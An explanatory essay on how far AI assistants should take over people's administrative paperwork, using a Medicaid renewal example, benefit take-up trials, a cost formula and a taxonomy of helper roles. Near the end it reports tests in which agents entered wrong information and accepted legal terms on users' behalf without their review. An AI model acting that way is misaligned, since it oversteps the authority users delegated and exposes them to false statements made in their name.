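# Should AI assistants take over users' forms, appeals and accounts?

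## What the burden is, and what it means for an assistant to take it on

Administrative burden is the effort and worry involved in dealing with an institution, including finding out what is on offer, completing forms, gathering proofs and waiting anxiously for an answer. It arises in benefit applications, tax returns, licence renewals, disputed bills and appeals. Webb's *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas*, written for the British government's AI Studio, cites an estimate that people in the UK spend 15 billion hours a year on personal administration, worth about £200 billion. AI assistants have begun to take on some of this work. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites other researchers' figure that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini are for help in dealing with government. Some assistants can only explain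 a rule or write a letter. Others, called agents, can also act, for example by using websites, sending messages or making calls. An agent can therefore complete a form and send it.

How much of this work an assistant should take over depends on what the work involves, and a single benefits renewal involves most of it. Suppose Ruth, who waits tables, has health cover through Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. Her cover runs out on 31 March 2027. Her state must first try to renew it using information it already holds, without contacting her. States usually start that check 60 to 90 days before cover ends, according to Georgetown CCF's *CMS Releases Guidance on 6 Month Medicaid Renewals for Expansion Adults* (2026). But Ruth changed jobs in the autumn, and the state can't tell from its records whether she still qualifies, so it posts her a partly completed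 form to return with proof of income within 30 days. The restaurant she left has closed and never sent her last pay slip. The form also has a box for "current monthly income", but Ruth's income changes every month.

If she sends nothing, the state can end her cover on 10 days' notice, even though she remains eligible. She could then ask for a hearing. If she succeeds, she will face another renewal by the end of September, because a 2025 law moves most adults in her part of Medicaid from yearly renewals to one every six months, starting with renewals scheduled from January 2027. The steps and time limits come from *Implementation of “Eligibility Redeterminations”* (2026), a letter to the states from CMS, the federal agency that oversees the programme.

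### Three kinds of cost

*Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) provides the usual way to divide up Ruth's trouble, into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service exists, whether one qualifies and how to get it. For Ruth, that means working out what the state means by "current" and "monthly" and whether her new wage is still low enough. Compliance costs are the effort of meeting the requirements, including the form, the pay slip, the deadline and any further demand an official chooses to make. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the loss of control over one's affairs. Ruth may spend most of February not knowing whether she will have insurance in April.

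These costs keep people from money and services they are legally entitled to. In surveys that Moynihan and colleagues gathered, 43% of those eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US payment to low earners, did not know about it. Among people who had not applied for food stamps, 40% cited the paperwork and 37% the difficulty of finding time. Take-up, the share of people entitled to a benefit who receive it, was close to 100% for Social Security pensions and about two-thirds for food stamps. These figures are more than a decade old, but the reason for the gap remains. A programme for people with low incomes has to separate the eligible from the ineligible, and applicants have to do much of that work. There is less evidence that psychological costs reduce take-up. When researchers sent letters meant to remove the stigma of the tax credit, take-up did not rise.

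Even experts can struggle with administrative burdens. Pamela Herd, who had taught courses on Medicaid for years, told the journalist Kalena Thomhave that she gave up for a time on an application for her disabled child, though she knew the child was eligible. Donald Moynihan, her husband and co-author, has a doctorate in public administration, and he recalled in the Ford School's *Rebuilding state capacity for inclusive economic transformation* that he had faced a pile of US immigration forms with no idea how to complete them. Herd and Moynihan (2025) note in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* that the people with the fewest resources and the greatest needs may struggle most. Small hurdles can also have large effects, because people put off a dull task today even when it protects something valuable next month, and Ruth's form could easily sit on the kitchen table for three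 weeks.

### Red tape and sludge

Ruth would probably call all of this red tape. Scholars use that phrase more narrowly. Their research on red tape has mostly followed employees who work under rules, and it has looked at the effort of compliance, leaving out confusion and worry. The dominant definition also excludes any rule with a legitimate purpose. Administrative burden carries no such verdict. If Medicaid is for people with low incomes, someone has to establish Ruth's income, and Moynihan and colleagues assume that burdens will often serve ends of this kind. (Some economists go further and defend certain burdens as ordeals, screens that only people who need a benefit will bear to pass.)

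Sludge is friction that makes it harder for people to get what they want or have a right to. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the word, having earlier popularised the opposite idea in their book *Nudge*, that small changes in how institutions present a choice can help people choose well. In *Sludge Audits*, Sunstein (2020) described sludge as "excessive or unjustified frictions" and found it in firms as well as public bodies. UChicago News gives the example of a newspaper that sells subscriptions with one click but accepts cancellations only by phone, during limited hours.

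Scholars disagree about whether sludge has to be deliberate. Thaler gave "friction and bad intentions" as its two marks in Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*. Sunstein's definition doesn't require bad intent and even allows for sludge that helps people by slowing down a rash decision. Newall (2022) compared the rival definitions in *What is sludge?* and favored a wider one, covering every technique that leaves people worse off by their own standards, with or without friction. Intent matters little in deciding what an assistant should do, because neither Ruth nor her assistant can tell whether someone made the income box vague on purpose, and getting past it takes the same work either way.

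The difference between sludge and burden does matter. The vague box on the form is sludge, and the evening Ruth loses to it is burden. An assistant may be able to save her the evening, but only the state can rewrite the box, and until it does, everyone else who gets the form loses an evening too.

### What an agent could lower

Schmitz and colleagues matched each of the three costs with abilities of AI agents that might reduce it. Their pairings are shortened below.

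| Cost | What the person faces | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Complex rules and procedures | Summarise them in plain language |
| Learning | Doubt about eligibility | Compare the person's data with the rules |
| Learning | Not knowing a benefit exists | Watch for entitlements and send alerts |
| Compliance | Forms and legal writing | Write text that fits the case |
| Compliance | Confusing websites | Navigate them on its own |
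| Compliance | Supporting documents | Find, format and attach them |
| Compliance | Deadlines and follow-ups | Track dates, then remind the user or reply |
| Psychological | Explaining the case afresh to each official | Keep the full history of the case |
| Psychological | Not knowing where the case stands | Check for news and alert the user only when needed |
| Psychological | Repeated demeaning contact | Handle rejections, follow-up calls and status checks |

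The pairings describe what agents could do. They are not measurements of how much burden anyone has shed.

They also differ in what the user has to hand over. An assistant needs only the state's rules to explain the income box, but it needs Ruth's email or files to find her pay slips. To follow up with the state, it needs a way to send messages or make calls as her representative, and permission to keep going while she is at work. So an assistant can greatly reduce learning costs without Ruth giving up any control, but it needs access to relieve most of the compliance and psychological costs.

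An assistant can't take over some of the work. It can search Ruth's inbox for the missing pay slip, but if the restaurant never sent one, it can only look up which other proofs the state accepts. It also can't know about any cash tips unless she mentions them. The form is partly meant to collect what Ruth knows about her own circumstances, and an assistant that doesn't ask her has to find the answers elsewhere or guess.

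The psychological rows need a separate caution because Moynihan and colleagues count loss of autonomy among the psychological costs. An agent that deals with the state out of Ruth's sight might ease her stress while leaving her with less say over her own case. Webb asks what an agent that specifically relieved the loss of autonomy would look like. It would have to do more than reduce the number of phone calls.

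### Absorbing, offloading and five levels of help

An assistant absorbs a step when it does the work itself on the user's behalf. It offloads the step when it leaves the work to the user, along with instructions or a draft, or passes it to another person, such as an adviser at a benefits clinic. A step counts as absorbed only if no person has to do anything more to complete it. The terms apply to steps rather than whole cases, since an assistant can absorb the search for documents and offload the signature. Neither term implies that the assistant chose well, since sending Ruth to a good adviser may serve her better than a confident attempt at the form.

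In Ruth's case, help could come at five levels:

1. Explain. The assistant tells her what the income box means in her state and which papers count as proof. She does the rest.
2. Draft. It writes a note about the missing pay slip and suggests an answer for each box. She corrects the text, copies it over and attaches the papers.
3. Fill in. It enters the answers on the state's own form and attaches the documents, then stops. She reads the form and sends it.
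4. Submit. It sends the form as well. This is where an attestation usually comes in, a signature or ticked box by which a person declares that the statements are true or accepts legal terms.
5. Manage the case. It watches for the state's reply, answers requests for more proof, keeps track of the deadlines and begins on the September renewal.

When an assistant only explains or drafts, the user still has to take the steps that count with the state. Once it starts filling in forms, the assistant takes over those steps one by one, and it needs more authority each time. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes such agents as "account-level proxies", which read information, complete forms and run multi-step tasks inside the user's own account. Their authority is derivative, meaning that it comes from the account holder and extends only as far as the holder permits. Delegation grants that authority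 for a stated task within stated limits. If Ruth lets an agent send the March form, she has not also let it answer whatever the state asks in April.

The lower levels carry risks too. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) recounts how New York City's MyCity chatbot, which only explained rules, told business owners that they could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips. Ruth can question an explanation before she acts on it, which gives her some protection. But she asked because she did not know the rule, so she would have trouble spotting a wrong explanation.

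Most of the AI use that officials have noticed so far is for drafting. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges in demand on public services that officials or other credible sources attributed to AI. In 87% of them, people had used language models to write text with little effort, and they almost always completed the rest of the process by hand. The sample overrepresents drafting because officials can recognise a machine-written letter more easily than a machine-completed form.

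### Where the burden goes

When the state renews someone's cover from its own records, that person never sees a form. The agency still has to do the work, using its databases and staff. Herd, Harvey and colleagues (2013) studied process changes that lifted burden from individuals in this way, and Herd and Moynihan (2020), in *Administrative burdens in the time of Covid-19*, argued that moving burdens from individuals to the government would get benefits to more people more quickly. Social Security works the same way. The government tracks hundreds of millions of people's earnings over their working lives so that pensioners don't have to prove them.

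An AI assistant moves the burden without changing the state's procedure. Some of the work comes back to Ruth, who has to check what the assistant wrote and, if it entered the wrong income, sort that out with the state. Some goes to the company that provides the assistant, which has to pay to run it and deal with complaints when it fails. The company may pass those costs on in the price, so that Ruth saves time but spends money. Private help has a mixed record here. *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality* (Herd and Moynihan, 2023) reviewed three decades of change in American social programmes and concluded that growing reliance on private providers to deliver benefits had left low-income people with more to navigate. Those providers were not AI assistants, but a subscription that only some claimants can afford could also widen the gap between richer and poorer claimants.

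Part of the burden also falls on the institution. Schmitz and colleagues report that some AI-assisted letters to German social courts have run to more than 4,000 pages, which court staff have to deal with. If enough claims arrive this way, the result is agentic flooding, in which AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a public service. Other claimants then wait longer and may also face new fees or compulsory appointments, which are hardest on people who are poor or have no agent to help them.

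The total burden is not fixed, though. Renewals every six months add work for both Ruth and her state. HFMA, the association of healthcare finance managers, reports that CMS has advised states to prepare for more administration and more requests for hearings. An agent that helps Ruth send a complete and accurate form can save work for both sides, because no official has to write back for missing proof. But an agent that sends twelve pages of legal argument about a pay slip mostly shifts the work to a caseworker.

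Before Ruth hands over her form, she needs to know when to delegate and how far up the five levels to go. She also needs the assistant to avoid misrepresentation, meaning a false or unauthorised statement made to an institution in her name. It could make one as early as the income box. The remaining question, which she can't settle herself, is what the state and the firms she deals with will do once a great many of their claimants and customers have agents too.

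## Whether doing the paperwork helps people more than explaining it

An assistant that explains the income box to Ruth helps her keep her insurance only if she then finishes the form. Researchers have measured how many people finish after getting an explanation, and how many more finish when someone also does the paperwork with them. The helpers were human in nearly all of these trials.

### Trials that separate explanation from help

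Eric Bettinger and colleagues ran an early trial of this kind with H&R Block, an American chain of tax preparers. Students who want government aid for college must file a form about their family's finances, which a tax preparer has usually just reviewed. The preparers completed the aid form with some low-income families and gave others only information about the aid they could expect and about nearby colleges. Information alone had no detectable effect, according to Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019). Information together with help raised college enrolment among high school seniors by 8 percentage points, or about a quarter. The help cost about $88 per participant, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions*. That is $1,100 for each extra student enrolled among those who depended on their parents, and $5,833 among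 independent adults.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's 2016 experiment in Pennsylvania gives a better idea of why help works. They randomly divided about 30,000 people aged 60 or over who were on Medicaid but not on SNAP, the US food assistance programme once called food stamps, into three groups. The first group was sent nothing. The second got a letter from the head of the state's human services department, saying that they probably qualified and giving a state phone number, with a reminder postcard eight weeks later if they hadn't called. The third got almost the same letter and postcard, but with the number of a non-profit, Benefits Data Trust. Its staff asked callers about their circumstances, filled in and sent the application, helped with the documents and dealt with the state's follow-up questions. Callers who went on to apply averaged 47 minutes on the phone.

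| Outcome | No contact | Letter | Letter and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled within nine months | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| Called the number | n/a | 29% | 30% |
| Applied, among callers | n/a | 31% | 60% |
| Average monthly benefit of those who enrolled | $146 | $115 | $101 |
| Outreach cost per extra enrollee | n/a | $20 | $60 |

Equal shares of the two groups called, so the difference in enrolment came from what happened after the call. The state also rejected about a quarter of applications in every group. The helpers therefore seem to have raised enrolment mainly by getting more callers to apply at all, and less by writing better applications. (They may have improved the forms while also drawing in weaker cases, which would hide the improvement.)

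The letter alone raised enrollment a lot, though, and at low cost. Earlier surveys had found that about half of the older and younger people who probably qualified for SNAP but didn't receive it didn't know they could, so the letter gave them useful information. Help cost about $6 more per person contacted, or roughly $85 for each person enrolled beyond those the letter alone would have reached. New enrollees received about $1,300 a year on average, so help was also cheap relative to the benefits.

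*Take-up of Social Benefits* (Castell, Gurgand and colleagues, 2025) describes two nationwide experiments with French job seekers that come closer to a comparison with software. In the first, with a sample of 40,000, researchers emailed people a link to an online simulator that worked out which benefits they could claim. Two-thirds of recipients clicked and 18% completed a simulation straight away, but the effect on take-up was small and statistically insignificant. In the second, social services invited half of 60,000 job seekers to a meeting, face to face or by phone, to check their eligibility for 15 benefits and start applications. Only 21% of those invited had the meeting. Among those who did, it raised the chance of receiving a new benefit within six months by 29%.

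The meetings did not increase take-up of health benefits. A different agency handled those claims, so the social workers could explain them but couldn't start them on the spot. The meetings increased take-up most for benefits with complicated forms. The benefits weren't randomly assigned simple or complicated forms, so other differences between them may explain part of this. The simulator may also have explained things less well than a person would. Still, all of these results fit the idea that the work of applying was the larger obstacle.

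Where applying is easy, help may add little. In *Interventions to bolster benefits take-up*, Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues (2025) ran four field experiments with 542,804 low-income households in California. Simple messages increased claims for tax credits and stimulus payments. According to a Harvard Kennedy School summary, proactive phone calls cost far more but did not appear to work better than the messages. The summary attributes this to the pandemic having already made these payments easier to claim, which left less for a helper to take over.

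### When institutions add or remove a step

Researchers can also compare people before and after an institution changes how hard it is to make a claim. The US Social Security Administration closed 118 field offices where staff had helped people apply for disability benefits. They took applications and collected records but did not make the medical decisions. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later. Applications fell by 10%, and the number of people who ended up with benefits fell by 16%. Longer drives explained only 4% of the drop in applications. Crowding at neighbouring offices explained 54%, and other difficulties of switching offices explained the rest.

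Ruth's renewal is more like the yearly SNAP renewals in San Francisco, which Homonoff and Somerville studied in *Program Recertification Costs* (2020). Recipients there had to send a form and proof of income and complete an interview with a caseworker. The interview was required for renewal, although the caseworker did not decide eligibility in it. The county assigned first interview dates in a rotation that was as good as random, but everyone had the same deadline, the last day of the month. The time to rebook a missed interview therefore ranged from about four weeks for people with early dates to a few days for people with late ones.

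Across roughly 40,000 cases, a late interview date lowered the chance of renewing SNAP by 10 percentage points, or 22%. The date has no bearing on whether a household is poor enough to qualify, so the process was removing people who would have kept their benefits with an earlier date. About three-quarters of them were back within weeks, but the others stayed off for at least a year and lost up to about $2,000 per person. People with late dates were no more likely to miss the first interview, but they were less likely to complete a later one. Homonoff and Somerville attribute much of the loss to people forgetting, or never noticing, an appointment that was then hard to rebook. An AI agent that read the appointment letter and rebooked the interview would address that problem more directly than one that explained SNAP's rules.

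Medicaid is the largest example. States could not remove people from the programme during the pandemic, but from April 2023 they rechecked everyone, a process called the unwinding. *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes* (Tolbert and Corallo, 2024) reports that over 25 million people lost cover and over 56 million kept it. States removed 69% of those who lost it, about 17 million people, for procedural reasons, meaning that their paperwork was incomplete and the state had not found them ineligible.

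Some of the 17 million had surely stopped qualifying, or had found other insurance and ignored the letter. But Alabama officials told legislators that about a quarter of the people removed there were covered again within 90 days (Fortune, 2024), so the state had put many of them through two rounds of paperwork to restore the coverage they already had.

States spared people the form most effectively by checking eligibility themselves. Of the people who kept their cover, 61% were renewed automatically. The share was 90% or more in Arizona, North Carolina and Rhode Island, and 11% or less in Pennsylvania and Texas. North Carolina removed 12% of the people it checked, according to KFF's *Medicaid/CHIP Monthly Enrollment Tracker*, and Texas removed more than half. North Carolina also widened eligibility in 2023, so automation can't explain the whole difference. An assistant is useful to Ruth only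 because her state's search of its records failed, and it can't make the state search more thoroughly.

### The argument that paperwork keeps out the right people

Economists who defend some burdens as ordeals would reply that the people who give up are mostly those who need the benefit least. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, gave the classic version of the argument. Suppose a benefit is worth 100 units of wellbeing to one person and 10 to another, and that claiming it costs each of them 11. The first will claim and the second won't. They suggested that the "tedious administrative procedures" in many programmes may sort people in this way. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

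1. The state can't observe need directly. It sees signs of need, such as reported income, which people can conceal or change.
2. People in greater need gain more from the benefit.
3. People know roughly what the benefit is worth to them and what claiming will cost, and they claim only if the gain is larger.
4. Claiming does not cost needy people so much more that it cancels their larger gain. Ideally it costs them less, as an hour in a queue costs a low earner less in lost wages than a high earner.
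5. The state can do more good with the money it saves than the ordeal does harm to the people who go through it.

The first two steps are plausible for most benefits. The third step fits badly with evidence from San Francisco, where people lost SNAP because they had little time to rebook an interview, and the households that dropped out were as needy as the average one. It also fits badly with evidence from Pennsylvania, where Finkelstein and Notowidigdo found signs that people underestimate what they would get from applying, and that needier people underestimate it more. In the disability study, the people who gave up after an office closed acted as if their time were worth about $100 an hour, though few of them can have earned close to that.

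The fourth step depends on the kind of burden. A queue takes time, but a disability application also takes concentration and some skill with forms, and people with less education may find it harder. After the offices closed, applications fell by 14% among people who had not finished high school and by 5% among college graduates. Deshpande and Li also tested directly whether the closures improved targeting. If they did, the people who still applied should be a more deserving group, and the agency should approve a larger share of them. But the number of recipients fell by 16% and the number of applicants by 10%, so the approval rate fell by about 7% (0.84 / 0.90 ≈ 0.93).

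Other results support the idea that the effort of applying screens out people who need help less. The people who enrolled because of the Pennsylvania letters and helpers were healthier, and qualified for less money, than those who enrolled unprompted. Of those who enrolled after being offered help, 37% got the minimum of $16 a month, against 19% of those who enrolled without being contacted. In France, too, the extra claimants received smaller amounts. Deshpande and Li cite an experiment in Indonesia in which requiring people to apply in person, instead of enrolling them automatically, mostly screened out richer households. Their own data also give the idea some support, since applications from the most severely disabled people fell by only 3% after the closures. The closures cost society 5.4 times what they saved by the agency's standard of who deserves benefits, but they saved more than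 they cost if only the most severe cases count as deserving.

But the trials that offered help could only measure its effects on people who accepted it. In Pennsylvania, the 70% of people who never called looked needier than the callers. Castell and colleagues estimated that a meeting would have raised the chance of getting income support by 19 percentage points among job seekers who stayed away, compared with 7 points among those who came. Getting help also takes effort, and the people who would gain most often don't manage it. So the finding that help reaches less needy people may partly reflect how hard the help was to get.

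An ordeal seems most defensible when it takes time and people choose deliberately whether to bear it. Forms and deadlines also test memory and literacy, which are poor guides to need. The case for ordeals concerns how a legislature should design a programme. Someone who qualifies for $16 a month is entitled to it, and an assistant working for that person should not withhold help to improve the state's targeting. Agents do weaken the ordeal as a screen, because a form that takes an agent's user almost no effort will sort people partly by whether they have an agent.

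### Trials of AI help

Evidence on AI help is much thinner. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Administrative Burden and Algorithmic Equity* says rigorous evidence is lacking, and the foundation is funding a randomised trial in which the sociologist Steven Lauterwasser will compare AI with human assistance in benefits enrolment. J-PAL's *The Best of Both Worlds?* describes a 2026 trial in Chile and Colombia that is closer to this question. In Chile's most vulnerable public schools, 15–20% of the students who win a place never complete the online enrolment. The researchers will randomly assign about 1,000 offers to an email, to reminders by WhatsApp and automated call, or to an AI agent that talks to the family, identifies the missing step and guides them through it. If reminders work as well as the agent, families were mostly forgetting, but if the agent works better, the portal itself was probably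 an obstacle.

The fullest results so far are about explanation given to professionals. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles a test of 45 difficult questions about SNAP. Some worked alone, while others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers set the share of correct suggestions in advance, from 53% to 100%. Caseworkers on their own got 49% of the questions right. Those with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, scored 27 points higher. They still got about a quarter of the questions wrong because they did not always take good advice. Caseworkers also took bad advice, and on easy questions a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds.

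The real chatbot behind the study, built by the company Nava, answered 85% of the questions correctly. Newer models may do better, but the experiment suggests that as advice becomes more accurate, what people do with it will not improve as much. These caseworkers had four years' experience on average, and Ruth would have less knowledge to check an answer against. The trial also measured correct answers rather than benefit payments. Caseworkers also used the chatbot in a 14-week pilot, and Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* notes that their use tended to decline over time.

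Guarino's team used AI-generated code to quickly build a tool for SNAP claimants, described in *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits*. It directly guided Californians who had missed a payment because of a problem with a periodic report. They could still file the form online after the deadline and perhaps avoid a new application. About 1,300 people used the tool in one month's payment cycle, which shows demand for the help but not how many would have fixed the problem without it.

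### How far the human results carry over

Some of what the human helpers did looks easy to transfer to an AI assistant. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo found no significant differences in how many callers each Benefits Data Trust employee got enrolled. This suggests the procedure mattered more than the individual helper's skill, and software can follow a procedure. When offices closed, crowding did far more damage than distance, and an AI assistant can serve many people at once. It is also available after Ruth's shift ends at eleven.

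Other parts are harder to copy. Pennsylvania gave Benefits Data Trust a list of people who probably qualified, and the first letter came from the state's own human services department. A commercial assistant usually has no such list and can't send letters from the state, so it helps only the people who open it. After the Social Security offices closed, the number of people filing online rose by 14%, but most of the increase came from high school graduates. People who had not finished high school lost the most from the closures, and they mostly didn't switch to filing online. French social workers kept claimants' attention on the task and answered questions as they came up, which a chat window may do less well for someone who is tired or embarrassed.

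Local knowledge and accountability also matter. An experienced adviser may know that Ruth's county office accepts a bank statement when an employer has closed, or that documents sent to one address tend to go missing. An assistant that knows only the published rules will miss this. If the adviser enters the wrong income, Ruth knows whom to ring, and the adviser has a supervisor and a working relationship with the office, which are reasons to put it right. Software needs some substitute for this accountability, at least a record of what it sent and a company that will answer for mistakes.

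The human trials are probably a fair guide to the direction of the effect, though not its size, for someone like Ruth who already uses an assistant. They are a poor basis for predicting what AI will do for people who would never use one.

### What this means for absorbing and offloading

The trials support having assistants take over the steps that require effort but no special knowledge of the user's life, such as copying answers into boxes, gathering documents, rebooking interviews and chasing replies. When a process has many such steps, an assistant that only explains them is likely to get results like those of the Pennsylvania letter, where fewer than a third of the people who called went on to apply. When the process is short, a reminder and a link may be enough.

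The trials give much less support to an agent that works without the user. The Pennsylvania helpers spent those 47 minutes getting answers from the applicants because the state's records could not establish who qualified. The main trials also didn't test whether submitting the form for people helps more than filling it in and handing it back. They can't show how much of the gain came from submission, so they don't settle whether Ruth's assistant should stop at the third of the five levels or go on to the fourth.

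They do suggest being careful with referrals. The French social workers could only point people towards health benefits, and take-up of those benefits did not change. If Ruth's assistant decides that she needs an adviser, it should book the appointment, with her permission, and send her papers ahead, because if it only gives her a phone number, she has another task to put off.

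## Deciding how much of a task the assistant should take over

Ruth's assistant can search her inbox for pay slips without troubling her, but it shouldn't guess her cash tips, though both go on the same form. One level of help rarely suits a whole renewal. It works better to ask six questions about each step:

1. Does the law require the person's own act? If so, the assistant prepares everything around that act and leaves the act itself to the user. Ruth's declaration that her answers are true is the obvious case.
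2. Who knows the facts? The assistant can look up anything in Ruth's documents or the state's rules. It has to ask about anything that only she knows.
3. What would an error cost? A mistyped phone number might delay a letter, but a wrong income could end her cover.
4. Can anyone undo it? Ruth can delete a draft, and she can usually correct a form she has sent. She may not be able to reopen an account she has closed.
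5. How close is the deadline? Waiting for Ruth's approval costs nothing in February and could cost her the insurance on 31 March.
6. What does the user want, and what can they do? Some people want to fill in every box themselves, and others can't read the form.

If the law requires Ruth's own act, or only she knows the answer, the assistant can't absorb the step, however skilled it is. Otherwise, the cost of an error and the chance of undoing it determine how carefully she needs to check the work. Within those limits, she should get the amount of help she wants. Her renewal might then divide up like this:

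| Step | The assistant's part | Ruth's part |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the income box | Explain the state's rule | Ask if it's still unclear |
| Find recent pay slips | Search her email and attach them | Permit the search once |
| Replace the missing pay slip | Look up what else the state accepts | Say which of these she has |
| State her monthly income | Work out a figure and show the sum | Add her tips and confirm the total |
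| Declare that the answers are true | Show her the full text | Read it and sign |
| Send the form | Send it and save the receipt | Approve it once |
| Answer a request for proof in April | Resend papers she has approved | Deal with anything new |

Deadlines complicate this because doing nothing is also a choice. Suppose it is the evening of 30 March and the form is ready, except that Ruth hasn't confirmed her tips or signed. The assistant can ring her, shorten the question to one line and, if she has allowed it to contact the state, ask whether the office will accept the form late. The deadline is a good reason to send the form with a note about the missing pay slip rather than wait until the papers are complete, but it doesn't make a guess about her tips any more accurate.

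It would be better to ask Ruth in February what the assistant should do if it can't reach her. People find such questions easier to answer about a realistic situation than about abstract "autonomy levels", according to Ad Hoc's *Designing for delegation*. Ad Hoc, which designs digital services for government, mocked up a business licence renewal in which an agent discovers that the owner has moved. The owner can have the agent stop and let them update the address, update it from motor vehicle records after confirming, or update it and finish the renewal on its own.

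In the mock-up, the owner's answer can then set the agent's permissions across government services. That is too broad, because someone who is happy to let an agent correct their address may not want it to estimate their income. Permission should cover only the task the person had in mind.

Another of Ad Hoc's screens shows what the owner might find the next morning. Between 2:12 and 2:34 am, the agent updated the address, paid a $75 fee, checked the owner's tax status and submitted the renewal. The screen has buttons to pause the agent, reverse its actions or contact a person. The software can always pause the agent, but only the agency can reverse most of these actions. The agency might refund the fee and accept a correction, but an official may already have acted on the application. The assistant should treat a step as reversible only if the institution will reverse it.

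### When checking is worth the time

Ruth's half-hour of checking may or may not be worth it, depending on how often the agent makes mistakes and what they cost. Her gain from delegating a form, compared with doing it herself, is:

Net gain = v(T − r) − [p(1 − c) − q]L

Here v is the value of an hour of her time, T is the number of hours the agent saves her, and r is the number of hours she spends reviewing its work. The agent makes a costly error with probability p, and she catches a share c of those errors. She would have made such an error herself with probability q, and each uncaught error costs her L. The first part of the formula is the value of the time she saves. The part in square brackets is the change in her risk of an uncaught error, and multiplying it by L gives the change in her expected loss.

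The figures in this example are invented. Ruth values her time at $15 an hour. Filling out the form herself would take three hours, with an 8% chance of an error that costs her $600, perhaps for a clinic visit and prescriptions while she is uninsured. Reviewing the agent's work would take her half an hour, and she would catch 80% of its errors.

| Agent's error rate | Net gain with review | Net gain without review |
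|---|---|---|
| 10% | $73.50 | $33 |
| 30% | $49.50 | −$87 |

If the assistant makes errors on 10% of forms and Ruth reviews its work, she saves two and a half hours, worth $37.50. Only 2% of forms then contain an uncaught error, compared with 8% when she fills them in herself, which saves her another $36 on average (6% of $600). Without the review, she saves the full three hours, worth $45, but her risk of an error rises from 8% to 10%, which costs her $12 on average.

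Reviewing the agent's work adds pcL − vr to her gain. The review costs $7.50 of her time, so on these figures it is worthwhile if the agent's error rate is above about 1.6%. Even without checking its work, she is better off using the agent than doing the form herself as long as its error rate is below 15.5%. She could gain a little from an agent that makes almost twice as many mistakes as she does, because it saves her an evening.

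That holds only when the stakes are modest. Suppose the loss is a $20,000 hospital bill. The agent with a 10% error rate now costs her $355 on average if she doesn't check its work, and gains her about $1,240 if she does. The three hours now hardly matter, and the decision depends on whether the agent's uncaught errors are rarer than her own.

The assumption that Ruth catches 80% of the errors is doubtful. With the agent that errs 30% of the time, she gains from delegating only if she catches more than half of them, and if she skims and catches only 20%, she loses $58.50. Experienced caseworkers in the Los Angeles trial often accepted a chatbot's wrong suggestions about SNAP. Ruth would probably notice the wrong employer, but she might well miss a misreading of the monthly income rule. Her review is most useful for facts about her own life. To check the rules, she would do better with a link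 to the state's guidance or a call to an adviser.

She also has no easy way to learn her agent's error rate. Ad Hoc's mock-up of an unemployment claim shows illustrative percentages for the agent's confidence in each part, from 95% for the required documents to 45% for coordination between states, and sends the low-confidence parts to a human reviewer. A company could publish real percentages based on what institutions did with the forms its agent completed. These would be more useful than the agent's own estimate of how well it had done.

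The formula leaves out things Ruth may care about, including the assistant's price, the privacy of her email and the relief of not having to think about the form. It also treats the assistant's errors as equal in harm to hers. They may be more harmful if she has to explain to an investigator a statement she never authorised.

### The roles of human helpers

Ruth could also ask who else loses something if the form is wrong. In *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?*, Propel, which makes an app for people who receive food benefits, sorts people who help others with official paperwork into three roles by how much responsibility they bear.

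| Role | What the helper does | Examples | Liability, in Propel's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assister | Explains programmes, helps gather documents, prepares applications | SNAP outreach workers, volunteer tax helpers | None of their own |
| Preparer | Takes responsibility for what they submit | Tax preparers, health insurance navigators and brokers | Liable for what they submit |
| Representative | Acts fully in the applicant's place | SNAP authorised representatives, Social Security appointed representatives | Takes on the legal risk of acting |

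A helper's liability usually adds to the user's rather than replacing it, so this account of liability is too simple. American taxpayers remain responsible for a return that someone else prepared. Under federal SNAP rules, a household must generally repay an overpayment caused by its authorised representative's mistake. Ruth therefore can't shed the risk by appointing a preparer or representative, but she does gain a helper who also has something to lose and so has a reason to be careful.

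Propel argues that AI agents should start as assisters. Preparers and representatives carry legal liability, an AI agent can't incur any under current US law, and the assister model has worked for decades in many government programmes. It proposes four principles for agents in this role:

- Agents identify the applications they have helped with and don't impersonate the user, and governments track how those cases turn out.
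- Agents never sign or tick a legal acknowledgement unless the user also sees the complete text.
- Users can always get into their own accounts, and can withdraw the agent's access without losing control of the case.
- Users get the chance to review anything that could affect whether they qualify or how much they receive.

Propel had tested leading agents on a SNAP application and found that they entered wrong information and accepted legal terms for the user. It also had in mind the failure of Benefit Assist, a feature that Intuit added to its tax software, TurboTax, in 2015 to apply for SNAP using people's tax data. Intuit named itself as the authorised representative and faxed the applications to the states without coordinating with them first. Some states received pages containing only special characters and symbols. The federal agency in charge of SNAP had to issue emergency guidance,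 and Intuit shut the feature down by 30 January.

Better software would have prevented the garbled faxes, but Intuit had also taken the widest of the three roles, becoming the official representative of families who, according to Propel, found the process confusing. An assister that sent a garbled form would have caused the same trouble at the state office without becoming the family's representative.

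### The case for a wider role

Propel concludes that agents should do less because they can't be liable, but that doesn't quite follow. Agents' lack of liability is a reason to work out who will be liable for their work. Users can sue the company that runs an agent, and that company could agree to answer for the agent's work, as a tax preparer does. Ruth would then have more protection than a volunteer assister can offer her.

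A helper's role also doesn't fully determine how much work the helper may do. Propel counts SNAP outreach workers as assisters. Benefits Data Trust staff in Pennsylvania did this kind of outreach, and they also submitted applications and followed up on them. An assister can therefore submit a form and even manage part of a case. Ruth can decide separately who submits the form and who is responsible for mistakes.

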